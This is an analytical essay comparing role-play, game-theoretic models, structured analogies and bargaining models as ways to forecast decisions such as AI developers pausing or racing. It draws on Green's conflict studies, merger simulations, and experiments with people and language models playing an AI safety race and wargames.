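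These estimates don't have to be very accurate to be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, a leader half a year ahead must see at least an 8 percent chance that its rival will pace before it will pace too if the hazard is 3 percent, and at least a 25 percent chance if the hazard is 2.5 percent. Suppose people playing the leader put that chance at 40 percent on average. Real executives would have to put it at a fifth of that to change the first forecast, but a little over half of that would change the second. Combining the methods shows how wrong the role-play can be before the forecast changes, which neither method could show alone.

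### From students to companies

A correction can be no more reliable than the data it is based on, and most of the data come from students playing for small sums. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect a sensitivity that fits one experiment to fit another with different subjects and payments, although it does in their pricing example. Erev's players earned 4 cents for each win, and nobody knows how to convert a sensitivity to cents into a sensitivity to market share or to the risk of a disaster.

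Research on how people value lotteries gives some idea of how well models predict in new settings. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, found that machine-learning algorithms predicted better than economic models in the setting the data came from, but the economic models carried over better to new settings. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tested theories using parameters from earlier studies. Expected utility theory kept 85 percent of the predictive success it had when fitted to the new data, prospect theory kept 66 percent, and disappointment aversion kept only 3 percent. A theory with a simple structure may therefore still predict well for a new group of people, but this has to be checked for each theory, and moving from individuals to companies is a much bigger step.

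Using a developer's own record avoids that step but creates another problem. Suppose a developer has released early in 73 percent of comparable cases. That fits a gap of 1 with *k* at 1, but it fits a gap of 0.5 with *k* at 2 equally well. Now a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on every early release. On the first reading, the chance of early release falls to 27 percent, and on the second to about 5 percent. No number of past launches without a fine could separate the two. Role-plays run with and without the fine might, since the two readings predict such different responses. (Researchers have also fitted a noisy evolutionary model to people's play in an AI race game, where they could vary the risk directly.)

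Combining the methods can also hide a mistake. Suppose the organiser believes that the first company to launch takes most of the customers, and writes this into the role descriptions. The players then rank losing the launch as a terrible outcome, the analyst enters a payoff of 4 for releasing first, and the model's equilibrium is a race. The role-play and the model agree, but both reflect the organiser's initial belief. Erev's weighting formula assumes that the errors of theory and data are unrelated, and here they are almost the same error. The model can also influence the role-play. If players see the payoff table before they meet, the session becomes a laboratory test of that table and is unlikely to reveal anything the analyst left out.

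Separate teams would reduce this risk, with one group writing the roles and another estimating payoffs from revenue data and public statements. The freedom to adjust is harder to control, because the sensitivity and the level-0 starting point are two more things an analyst can change after seeing a decision. The analyst therefore has to record both beforehand, along with the payoffs and the forecast from role-play alone, so that someone can later check whether the model improved that forecast.

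## Which method has predicted real decisions better

Kesten Green has twice compared role-players with game theorists on real conflicts whose outcomes he already knew. Both times, students playing the parties picked the actual decision much more often than the game theorists did. Equilibrium models have also been tested, chiefly on political bargaining and on the prices companies charge after a merger. Those tests used different questions from Green's, so a forecaster can't simply rank the methods by their percentages.

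### Green's eight conflicts

Participants read a usually disguised account of a real conflict and chose its outcome from a list of three to six decisions. For the 2002 study, Green emailed 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society or readers of a newsletter on dynamic games. Of these, 21 sent in forecasts and 72 replied that they were too busy. The forecasters had a median of about six years' experience with game theory and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, working alone and without pay. Students read the same accounts and either guessed the decision or role-played the parties in groups, usually for an hour or less.

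In 2005 Green added three conflicts that should suit game theorists. He had found five studies that applied game theory to real conflicts, and he inferred from them which kinds of conflict the researchers thought the theory could handle. These included civil unrest, responses to a new competitor, disputes over a shared resource, and rivalry among a few parties who know each other and interact repeatedly. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

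| Conflict | Chance | Students guessing | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest: Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 55% Pay Plan: American football players seek a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel: an appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover: one telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
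| Zenith Investment: managers disagree about buying new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Personal Grievance: an employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute: Iraq and Syria come close to war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses Dispute: nurses strike over a pay offer | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The 23 game theorists did no better than students who guessed, and both groups did little better than chance. The averages cover 101 forecasts by the game theorists, 354 by the students and 105 by role-playing groups. The working paper, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green 2004), gave slightly different counts.

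Role-play predicted decisions more accurately than the game theorists did in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 times. The average gap was 31 percentage points. The conflicts weren't a random sample, because Green needed ones with good public accounts or participants willing to talk to him. If they had been, a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap would run from about 21 to 41 points.

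Role-play's advantage grows when a forecaster runs several sessions and takes the most common result. That result was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three. The exception was Artists Protest, in which the government gave in to the artists. Four of the 14 role-play groups chose that outcome, and nine others chose something close to it.

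People interested in conflicts did not expect these results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate each method would be. The median answers were 50 percent for game theorists, 40 percent for role-play and 30 percent for novices guessing.

The 2002 study also included the case of Panalba, the drug that Upjohn's board refused to withdraw. It is the only conflict in which the game theorists beat the role-players, by 84 percent to 76. After seeing the results, Armstrong excluded the case because nobody in that role-play met an opposing party. Green also excluded it in 2005. With Panalba included, the averages over nine conflicts are about 37 percent for game theorists and 63 percent for role-play. Game theorists then do somewhat better than guessing, but role-play keeps most of its lead.

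Panalba matters more to a forecast about AI developers than this small change in the averages suggests. Upjohn's directors decided among themselves and followed their commercial interest. Green cites the economist Herbert Gintis, who thought that people act like self-interested calculators in anonymous markets but behave quite differently face to face. Gintis added that standard economics already predicts behavior in anonymous markets well without game theory.

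### A takeover battle

Telco Takeover is the closest of the eight to competition between AI developers, because the two parties were companies of unequal size in the same industry. In 2001 the managers of CenturyTel, a regional American telephone company, offered to sell their mobile business to Alltel, a somewhat larger rival. Alltel declined, and shortly afterwards offered to buy all of CenturyTel for 40 percent more than its share price at the time.

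CenturyTel's board was reluctant to sell and took measures to prevent a takeover. Its longtime chairman owned a large block of shares, and managers and staff owned shares too. Alltel then appealed directly to the outside shareholders. Participants had to predict whether the companies would make a deal and, if so, whether it would follow CenturyTel's offer, Alltel's offer or something in between. In March 2002 Alltel bought the mobile business, which CenturyTel had originally wanted to sell, for $1.65 billion.

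None of the seven game theorists predicted the outcome of this conflict. Four of the ten role-playing groups did, as did 29 percent of the students who guessed. The samples are too small to prove much. If role-players and game theorists were equally accurate here, all four correct answers would still come from the role-players about 9 percent of the time.

An analyst who treated CenturyTel as a single party that wanted the highest price might well have expected it to sell to Alltel. The people who ran CenturyTel had other things to lose, including their independence. AI developers also have founders with personal stakes, boards that don't always agree with them and outside investors a rival could try to win over. But Alltel and CenturyTel only had to agree on a sale. They weren't deciding how fast to build something dangerous, and no third company could take advantage of a delay.

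### Objections to the comparison

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published several commentaries with the 2002 study. Some of the game theorists Green had emailed also objected, including four who said they had too little information to make a forecast. One wanted to know more about the parties' preferences and the institutions they worked in before choosing a model. Green had described the situation and the roles but hadn't assigned payoffs to the outcomes.

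Green answered that everyone had the same material, and that it was about as much as someone could realistically collect during a conflict. This is a good answer for a manager who wants to know whom to ask for a quick opinion, but a poor one for an analyst who plans to spend a month estimating payoffs from revenue figures, customer surveys and past launches.

Green also checked whether the game theorists had rushed their forecasts. In the 2002 study, forecasts that took up to 25 minutes were right 36 percent of the time, and those that took more than 40 minutes were right 40 percent of the time. An extra quarter of an hour therefore makes little difference, but the study can't show the effect of an extra week because nobody spent that long. More experience didn't help either. In the combined data, theorists with fewer than five years' experience were right 38 percent of the time, and those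 with five or more years were right 29 percent of the time.

A more serious objection is that Green tested game theorists, not game theory. He asked the theorists how they had reached their forecasts and had five honours students who had taken courses covering game theory rate the answers from 0 to 10. The average rating was 2.6 for evidence of game-theory knowledge and 2.2 for applying it. The 33 forecasts with higher ratings for knowledge were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the other 64, a difference that chance could explain. In 2005 Green accepted that he had no evidence that anyone had built a formal model, and that it was reasonable to say game theory itself remained untested. He suggested testing it with a study that would require game theorists to supply their models.

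His results are evidence against relying on a game theorist's opinion. They are much weaker evidence against the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Han and colleagues, or Fudenberg and Koh, because anyone can inspect those models' payoffs and predictions. But the game theorists he asked chose not to build models, even though their names would appear in print. Six of those who refused to take part said that applying game theory to such problems wasn't appropriate, and one wrote of real situations, "I don't see how it can predict the outcomes".

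The choice of conflicts is also open to criticism. Paul Goodwin, like Erev and his co-authors, suggested in 2002 that game theorists might do better on some other kinds of conflict, so Green added three more. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26 percent on the five earlier conflicts to 39 percent on the new ones, though all of their correct forecasts on the new ones were for Water Dispute and Personal Grievance. Role-players scored 63 percent on the three new conflicts.

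Armstrong also checked for another possible bias, that researchers might pick conflicts because the outcomes are surprising, which would make guessing look bad. He compared the conflicts that students found easy to guess with those they found hard, and role-play reduced the error by about half in both groups. He had also asked game theorists to suggest conflicts of their own, but none had done so by the time he wrote.

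Both researchers favoured role-play before the studies began. Armstrong had promoted it as a forecasting method for years, and in an earlier review he reported that role-players were right in 56 percent of 143 predictions, compared with 16 percent of 172 by unaided experts. Most of Green's data for four of the original six conflicts came from the same work, so the two sets of results are not independent. Armstrong also disclosed that he told Green in advance, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the 2002 paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. He expected reviewers to reject it otherwise, because Green had broken every rule of his "Author's Formula" for getting papers accepted, including by challenging existing beliefs and writing clearly about an important problem.

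This is an uncomfortable way to publish a disputed result, even though Armstrong was open about it. He argued that the design favoured the game theorists, who were volunteers with a professional interest in doing well, while many of the students were a captive audience in a lecture theatre. A slanted description also seems unlikely to have produced the gap. Green knew the real outcome when he wrote some of the descriptions and might have let it show, but the game theorists and the guessing students read those descriptions too. Bias in how he ran the role-play sessions is more plausible, and only researchers with no stake in the method could rule it out. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the commentators, Green (2002) invited advocates of game theory to repeat the study.

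### Why role-play might work

Some of the 2002 commentators were mainly interested in why one method had predicted better. Gary Bolton argued that designing a good role-play already requires knowledge of game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a summary of George Wright's commentary. If so, the comparison did not fully separate role-play from game theory. Yet Green and Armstrong wrote most of their descriptions from newspaper and magazine reports, a documentary and interviews, and their procedure does not include listing payoffs.

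Hersh Shefrin thought role-play does well because the players make the same mistakes as the people they represent. *behavioral decision making forecasting* (2014), a summary of his commentary, describes an auction for one dollar at Harvard Business School in which the runner-up also had to pay. Bids rose a cent at a time. When they reached a dollar, the runner-up reasoned that it was better to bid $1.01 and lose a cent than to lose 99 cents. The other bidder could reason the same way, and the organisers stopped the auction at $3.10. Shefrin preferred a game-theoretic model that includes such biases, so he was closer to the combined approach than to Green's.

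Wright offered another explanation. Almost everyone has some experience of quarrels and how they end, but Wright suspected that people draw on it only when they are caught up in the argument themselves, not when they read a page about a steel company. The results for "role thinking", in which forecasters only imagine themselves in each party's place, fit this idea. Green and Armstrong tested it on nine conflicts with 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates. The postgraduates were right 31 percent of the time and the undergraduates 33 percent, while groups that acted out the roles were right 60 percent of the time.

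If Wright is correct, role-play should work best when the real dispute resembles one the players have lived through. Students know what it is like to feel underpaid or to refuse a bad offer, but they are unlikely to have faced a decision like that of a developer who has spent a billion dollars on a training run and then learns that the model may be dangerous.

Wright's commentary also helps explain why the game theorists did no better than students. He and Fergus Bolger had reviewed 20 studies of expert judgement. Experts performed well in six, on tasks such as forecasting the weather, poorly in nine, and had mixed results in the rest. Bolger and Wright concluded that experts do well when the task falls within their professional experience and they can learn from their results. A game theorist rarely finds out whether a forecast about a strike was right. People who follow AI companies can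 check their forecasts of model launches every few weeks, but they have had very few chances to check forecasts of pauses.

### Asking for similar cases

Role-play needs several people for each forecast. Another method, structured analogies, needs only one expert on the relevant kind of conflict. The expert lists similar past conflicts, rates how closely each resembles the present one, and matches each past outcome to one of the possible decisions. Someone else then derives the forecast from those answers by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case. Because the expert never makes an overall guess, a vivid hunch is less likely to override the evidence.

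For his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) collected 60 forecasts that experts working alone had made from analogies, and 45 percent were right. Experts who used no formal method were right about a third of the time, and role-play was right 62 percent of the time. The published study, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), reports 46 percent for analogies and 32 percent for unaided experts. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 percent of the time. That is almost as good as role-play, but the researchers could identify this subgroup only after the experts had answered.

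To forecast whether a developer will join a rival's pause, an expert might list drug companies that withdrew a product, chemical companies that agreed to phase one out, and the two AI delays of autumn 2026. None of these cases is very close. A drug company that waits may lose sales, but it doesn't usually expect a rival that reaches the market first to dominate the whole economy. Few people outside the companies have direct experience of such decisions, either. Structured analogies are therefore likely to do better on familiar questions, such as whether a company will sign a voluntary code or sue over a new rule, for which other industries provide dozens of cases.

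### Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has the best-known forecasting record on the game-theory side. (He is not the Bueno de Mesquita who co-wrote the 2026 paper on AGI and existential risk.) His model predicts the result of political bargaining from experts' judgments of what outcome each party wants, how much influence it has and how much it cares about the issue. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argues that experts have collected many facts but that nothing in their training teaches them to turn those facts into predictions, so he uses the model for that step.

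A simple version of such a calculation places the parties on a line. Suppose three parties are bargaining over how many days a developer must test a model before using it. The numbers are invented.

| Party | Wants | Influence | How much it cares | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0 days | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Developer B | 10 days | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Regulator | 30 days | 100 | 0.7 | 70 |

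Each party's weight is its influence multiplied by how much it cares about the issue. The starting forecast is the position at which the weights, added up from one end, first pass half the total. The total is 130, so the weights must pass 65. The two developers together reach only 60, so the forecast is the next position, 30 days. If B cared as much as A does, its weight would rise to 40 and half the total would rise to 75. The developers would then have a combined weight of 80, and the forecast would fall to 10 days even though no party had changed the number of days it preferred.

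Bueno de Mesquita's full models also simulate the bargaining itself, in which the parties put pressure on each other, learn from the responses and may change position until the bargaining settles. In Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011), he says the model assumes that each party likes an outcome less the further it is from the party's favourite, and that parties update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

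The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tested the model against its own analysts. Stanley Feder, a former senior CIA analyst, told the Hoover Institution that the agency had used it on scores of issues before the events took place and "found the model to be accurate 90 percent of the time". This timing is a strength because nobody could adjust the inputs to fit a known result. Most of Green's conflicts had ended before anyone forecast them.

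The 90 percent still can't be compared with role-play's 62 percent. Green's participants chose one decision from a short list and would have been right 28 percent of the time by guessing at random. Feder's figure has no such baseline, and many political questions have an easy answer, such as that a government will keep its present policy. In an article for the CIA's internal journal, since declassified, Feder reported that the agency's analysts had usually been right too. The model's substantial advantage was in precision, which is not what people usually take the 90 percent to show. It hit the exact outcome about twice as often as the analysts did.

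The model also depended on experts for its inputs, so a good result shows that experts and a model together can predict better than experts alone. That supports combining judgement with equilibrium reasoning, but it doesn't show that a model of the payoffs is enough without expert judgement.

*The New Nostradamus* credits Bueno de Mesquita with more than 2,000 "uncannily accurate" predictions. A count of successes is weak evidence of accuracy without a count of failures, and outsiders can't examine forecasts that remain secret. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner called for public tests of such claims, using forecasts clear enough that anyone who could see the future would know whether they had come true. Bueno de Mesquita replied, "Bring on the questions and let's start testing." He suggested also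 checking the path that his model predicts, including how each party's position and influence change during the bargaining. This would be a much harder test than checking only the final outcome, because a model can predict the right outcome for the wrong reasons.

### Market entry, mergers and prices

Economists have tested equilibrium models more directly on markets, where companies leave records of prices and sales. Green reviewed the evidence available in 2001 and found little. Ghemawat and McGahan had found that game-theory models explained past prices among American makers of large turbine generators better than an analysis that ignored rivals' reactions. Gruca, Kumar and Sudharshan modelled how established companies respond to a new competitor. Their predictions matched observed behaviour in more situations than an alternative model's did, but they didn't report how many were right.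 In a laboratory game about a shared resource, by contrast, Keser and Gardner found that equilibrium failed to predict what individual players did, even though all of them were students who had learned game theory.

Ghemawat and McGahan expected game theory to forecast best when a few competitors know each other well and meet repeatedly, which describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Green counted five of his eight conflicts as meeting those conditions. In those five, game theorists' forecasts were correct 30 percent of the time on average, and role-players' 58 percent. But these results are weak evidence about rival companies setting prices, because four of the conflicts were disputes over pay, public funding or a job grade, and the fifth took place inside one company.

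Merger simulation provides a cleaner test. Suppose a company raises its price and loses ten customers, four of whom go to a particular rival. If the company buys that rival, it keeps those four customers, so raising the price becomes more attractive. A merger simulation uses past sales to estimate how customers move between products. It then assumes that every company sets its most profitable price given the others' prices, solves for the equilibrium under the new ownership, and compares the result with prices before the merger. Competition authorities use these simulations to decide whether to block a deal, and a few years later anyone can compare the predictions with actual prices.

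Merger simulations have had mixed results. The economist Craig Peters tested them on American airline mergers of the 1980s and found that standard simulations did not generally forecast fares accurately. Much of the error arose either because the airlines' costs changed after the merger or because they stopped competing in the way the model assumed. Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven's simulation of a merger between painkiller makers in Sweden was more accurate. It predicted that the merging companies' prices would rise by about a third, and they rose by about 40 percent. It was less accurate on details such as how much other companies would raise their prices in response.

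An equilibrium model can therefore forecast both the direction and the size of a company's response to a new situation when the analyst has good data on customers and the companies keep competing as before. The airline results show how quickly the forecast can fail when companies change how they compete.

### From these records to AI developers

Green's results apply most directly when a few people from two organisations deal with each other and then decide, as they would if Anthropic privately asked OpenAI to match a pause, or if a developer negotiated the terms of a release with a regulator. For a deal between rivals, 40 percent is probably a better guide to role-play's accuracy than 62 percent, because role-players scored 40 percent on Telco Takeover, the only conflict between competing companies. That is still better than chance, and the most common of the ten results was correct.

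Role-play can also give a useful warning when its most common result is wrong. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and its publisher, John Wiley. People who guessed gave a 12 percent chance that the contract would end. The role-play estimate was 42 percent, and the contract did end. If four out of ten role-play groups walked away from a safety agreement, a regulator would have good reason to prepare for that outcome.

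An ordinary model launch is more like the Panalba case, because developers watch each other's announcements but seldom meet before setting a date. Most game theorists predicted the Panalba decision correctly just by asking what the company would gain. One drug company's decision in the 1960s is very weak evidence for a general rule, however, and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is an obvious exception. Still, there is little reason to pay for ten role-plays when a simple commercial calculation strongly favors one prediction.

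Bueno de Mesquita's approach suits legislation, where many parties want different versions of the same rule and must end up with one. It suits release dates much less well, because each developer can choose its own. Its inputs may also be less reliable for AI than for the politics of a country that CIA analysts had studied for years. A developer's influence in Washington and the importance it attaches to a bill can both change within months.

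Merger simulations would be useful if one developer bought another and a regulator wanted to predict subscription prices. Even then, the cost of running AI models changes so fast that errors like those in the airline forecasts seem likely. The problem is worse for safety decisions. Airlines know how many passengers they lose when fares rise by 10%, but no developer has published how many customers it loses by testing for another month, and nobody has a comparable estimate of what a developer would lose in a disaster.

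## How people and language models play race games

Researchers can check an equilibrium prediction by paying people to play the race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using the payoffs from the repeated race model that Han had helped develop. Another group then gave the same game to language models. Role-play would be far cheaper if the models behaved like people.

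### The race and its equilibria

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them to play companies in a technological race. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the points.

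A company that won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the experimental group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had worked unsafely in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A company that finished behind faced no setback and kept its earnings from the rounds.

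The table shows the expected total for a race of average length if each player is either always safe or always unsafe, where *p* is the maximum risk.

| Payoff to the player in the row | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 50 + 9 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − *p*)(100 + 21.6) = 121.6(1 − *p*) | (1 − *p*)(50 + 18) = 68(1 − *p*) |

"Always safe" is an equilibrium when 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which means *p* is at least 0.515. "Always unsafe" is an equilibrium when 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which means *p* is at most 0.921. The theory predicts that both players will be unsafe when *p* is below 0.515 and safe when it is above 0.921, and either outcome is an equilibrium in between. It therefore predicts unsafe play in the 10 percent group and allows both outcomes in the other two.

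Real players can also react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With these added, "always safe" is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards beats an always-safe rival by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who is unsafe for one round has a 10 percent chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe.

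With these strategies available, the equilibria at 10 and 60 percent are almost entirely unsafe play. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start safely and then copy the rival. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who does this loses by half a step and never faces the setback. That is worth about 17 points, while playing unsafely from the start is worth about 7 because the setback would probably wipe out any prize the player won.

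### What people did

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The table compares these decisions with both versions of the theory. The figures for copying strategies come from a simulation that Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In the simulation, successful strategies spread through a population.

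| Maximum risk | Unsafe play in equilibrium, fixed strategies | Predicted unsafe play, with copying | Unsafe play by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 0% or 100% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 0% or 100% | 2% | 56% |

Adding more realistic strategies made the forecast more precise but less accurate. It predicted that unsafe play would almost disappear between 60 and 90 percent, but the rate of unsafe play did not change. Ignoring the payoffs and guessing 50 percent every time would have been more accurate in all three groups.

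Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses: that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect their play. The data supported neither. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results surprised them. This group played unsafely more often, and the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, and the difference in play was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

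The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their rival made one. In the fullest regression, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. In another regression, which allowed each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, the factor was about 1.3 and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

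The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and lost significance when the regression left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just been unsafe, the estimated odds rose with a lead instead. Unsafe work also moves players forward, so the leaders at any moment include many people who favour it. Pham and colleagues report that winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The experiment therefore only weakly supports a forecast that a developer will cut corners because it has fallen behind. Every participant also had a rival, so the results can't show how much unsafe work competition causes.

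Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted a noisy version of their evolutionary model. Its players compare their strategy with another player's and switch with a probability given by the formula from quantal response equilibrium, where *β* is their sensitivity to the gap in expected payoff. At a *β* of 2, a gap of 50 points makes switching practically certain, which produces the sharp predictions in the table. The best fit had a *β* of 0.01, so players switch 62 percent of the time at the same gap, compared with 50 percent when there is no gap. Players also picked a strategy at random 5 percent of the time.

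The noisy model reproduces the overall pattern of the results, but this is a weak test. The model has two adjustable numbers and only three group medians to match, and the researchers chose its strategies after seeing how people played. An even mixture of the four strategies would produce unsafe choices half the time in a nine-round race, whatever the risk. So the model's close fit to people's behaviour comes largely from assuming that payoffs hardly matter. A better test would be to keep both numbers fixed and predict play in a new race, perhaps with a smaller prize or three players.

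The participants were strangers who played one race for about the price of a coffee, so their choices don't show that companies would ignore a risk of 90 percent. But an analyst who expects companies to follow the equilibrium more closely than these players did needs evidence from companies.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues first checked whether a language model could follow the game. They collected 685 answers about the game from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. A model like this can produce a plausible series of moves without keeping track of who is ahead. Larger models can do much harder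 calculations, but Pham and colleagues didn't put the full set of questions to the seven models they compared with people.

That comparison used the first five rounds of races by 60 players for each model and by 340 people. The researchers also sorted the human players into four patterns of behaviour and matched each model's races to the nearest pattern. Nearly nine in ten people were either cautious starters or aggressive starters who tended to respond in kind.

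| Player | Unsafe choices | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 0% | 77% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% |

People's average was near the middle because some played cautiously and others aggressively. Most of the models kept to a much narrower range of behaviour, so the choice of model could determine whether a simulated race looked safe or dangerous.

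A language model can play unsafe about as often as people do and still be a poor guide to how they respond to a rival. GPT-5.4-nano's rates of unsafe play at the three risk levels were 58, 50 and 57 percent, fairly close to people's. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's next move. The rival's previous move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. A forecaster who used GPT-5.4-nano to predict how one developer would respond to another cutting corners could therefore be misled. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in the weight of the rival's previous move, at 51 percent, but it played unsafe less than half as often as they did.

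Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe work almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was high. Equilibrium theory describes this behaviour much better than it describes people's. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of research on models in strategic games, cites a similar result from bargaining, where more reasoning capacity moved play towards equilibrium rather than the human average. A more capable model may therefore be a worse stand-in for an ordinary participant because it plays closer to equilibrium. It is an open question whether AI executives, with their analysts and advisers, behave more like Claude Opus 5 or like people recruited online.

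The wording of the game also mattered. When Pham and colleagues presented the race as a contest between technology companies, the Qwen model never chose unsafe work at any risk level. Under other stories with identical rules, it chose unsafe work up to a third of the time. In another version, which replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story affected the results only when P meant safe. The model had failed a comprehension test for this version, so its moves probably reflected the prompt more than any strategy.

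A description of the player's character had a much larger effect. Pham and colleagues wrote six personas, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious persona to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. A role description can therefore determine the outcome of a simulation with language models.

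Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16, 27 and 22 percent, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano's was 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of rivals, although most of the equilibrium models imply that it would. These figures are weak evidence about competition because the payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of players.

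### Language models in wargames

A wargame has no payoff table, so it is closer to role-play. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, software in which language models can play the parties and act as moderator. Snow Globe runs an exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, while a group of people might take 20 minutes or more. An organiser could therefore repeat a scenario hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time.

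Hogan and Brennen ran a small simulation of a border crisis between two fictional countries. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were doves, in 4 when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were hawks. The result makes sense, but it partly reflects the instructions, because the hawks' descriptions told them to pursue their goals even if it meant starting a war. Hogan and Brennen warn against relying heavily on the raw probabilities.

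*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) offers the best comparison with experts. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same crisis. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models matched the experts less closely. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to discuss their options until they agreed. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony". Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive decisions.

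In Lamparth and colleagues' study, describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference, but personas changed the results dramatically in Pham and colleagues' race. One likely reason is that Lamparth and colleagues had a single model write a whole team's conversation, while Pham and colleagues put the persona directly into the prompt for each decision. Anyone who casts a language model as Sam Altman therefore has to test whether the description affects the model's decisions too little or too much.

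Those OpenAI models are old now. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and options that graduate students had used in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match 17 to 33 percent of the time, and the models did hardly better than that in the second round. Only one group of students played each role, so nobody knows how often a second group would have agreed with the first, which would be the fairest standard for the models.

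The models in Solopova's study mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, cooperation and lower risk. Other research has found that models tend to act cooperatively too. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment cited by *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, models cooperated 65 percent of the time and people 37 percent. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had language models run competing firms that each decided how much to produce. Without any agreement, the models held back production and drove prices to as much as double the equilibrium level. They competed well against opponents programmed to play the equilibrium, so misunderstanding the market probably didn't cause the high prices. If one model plays every AI developer, the role-play may show more restraint than real rivals would.

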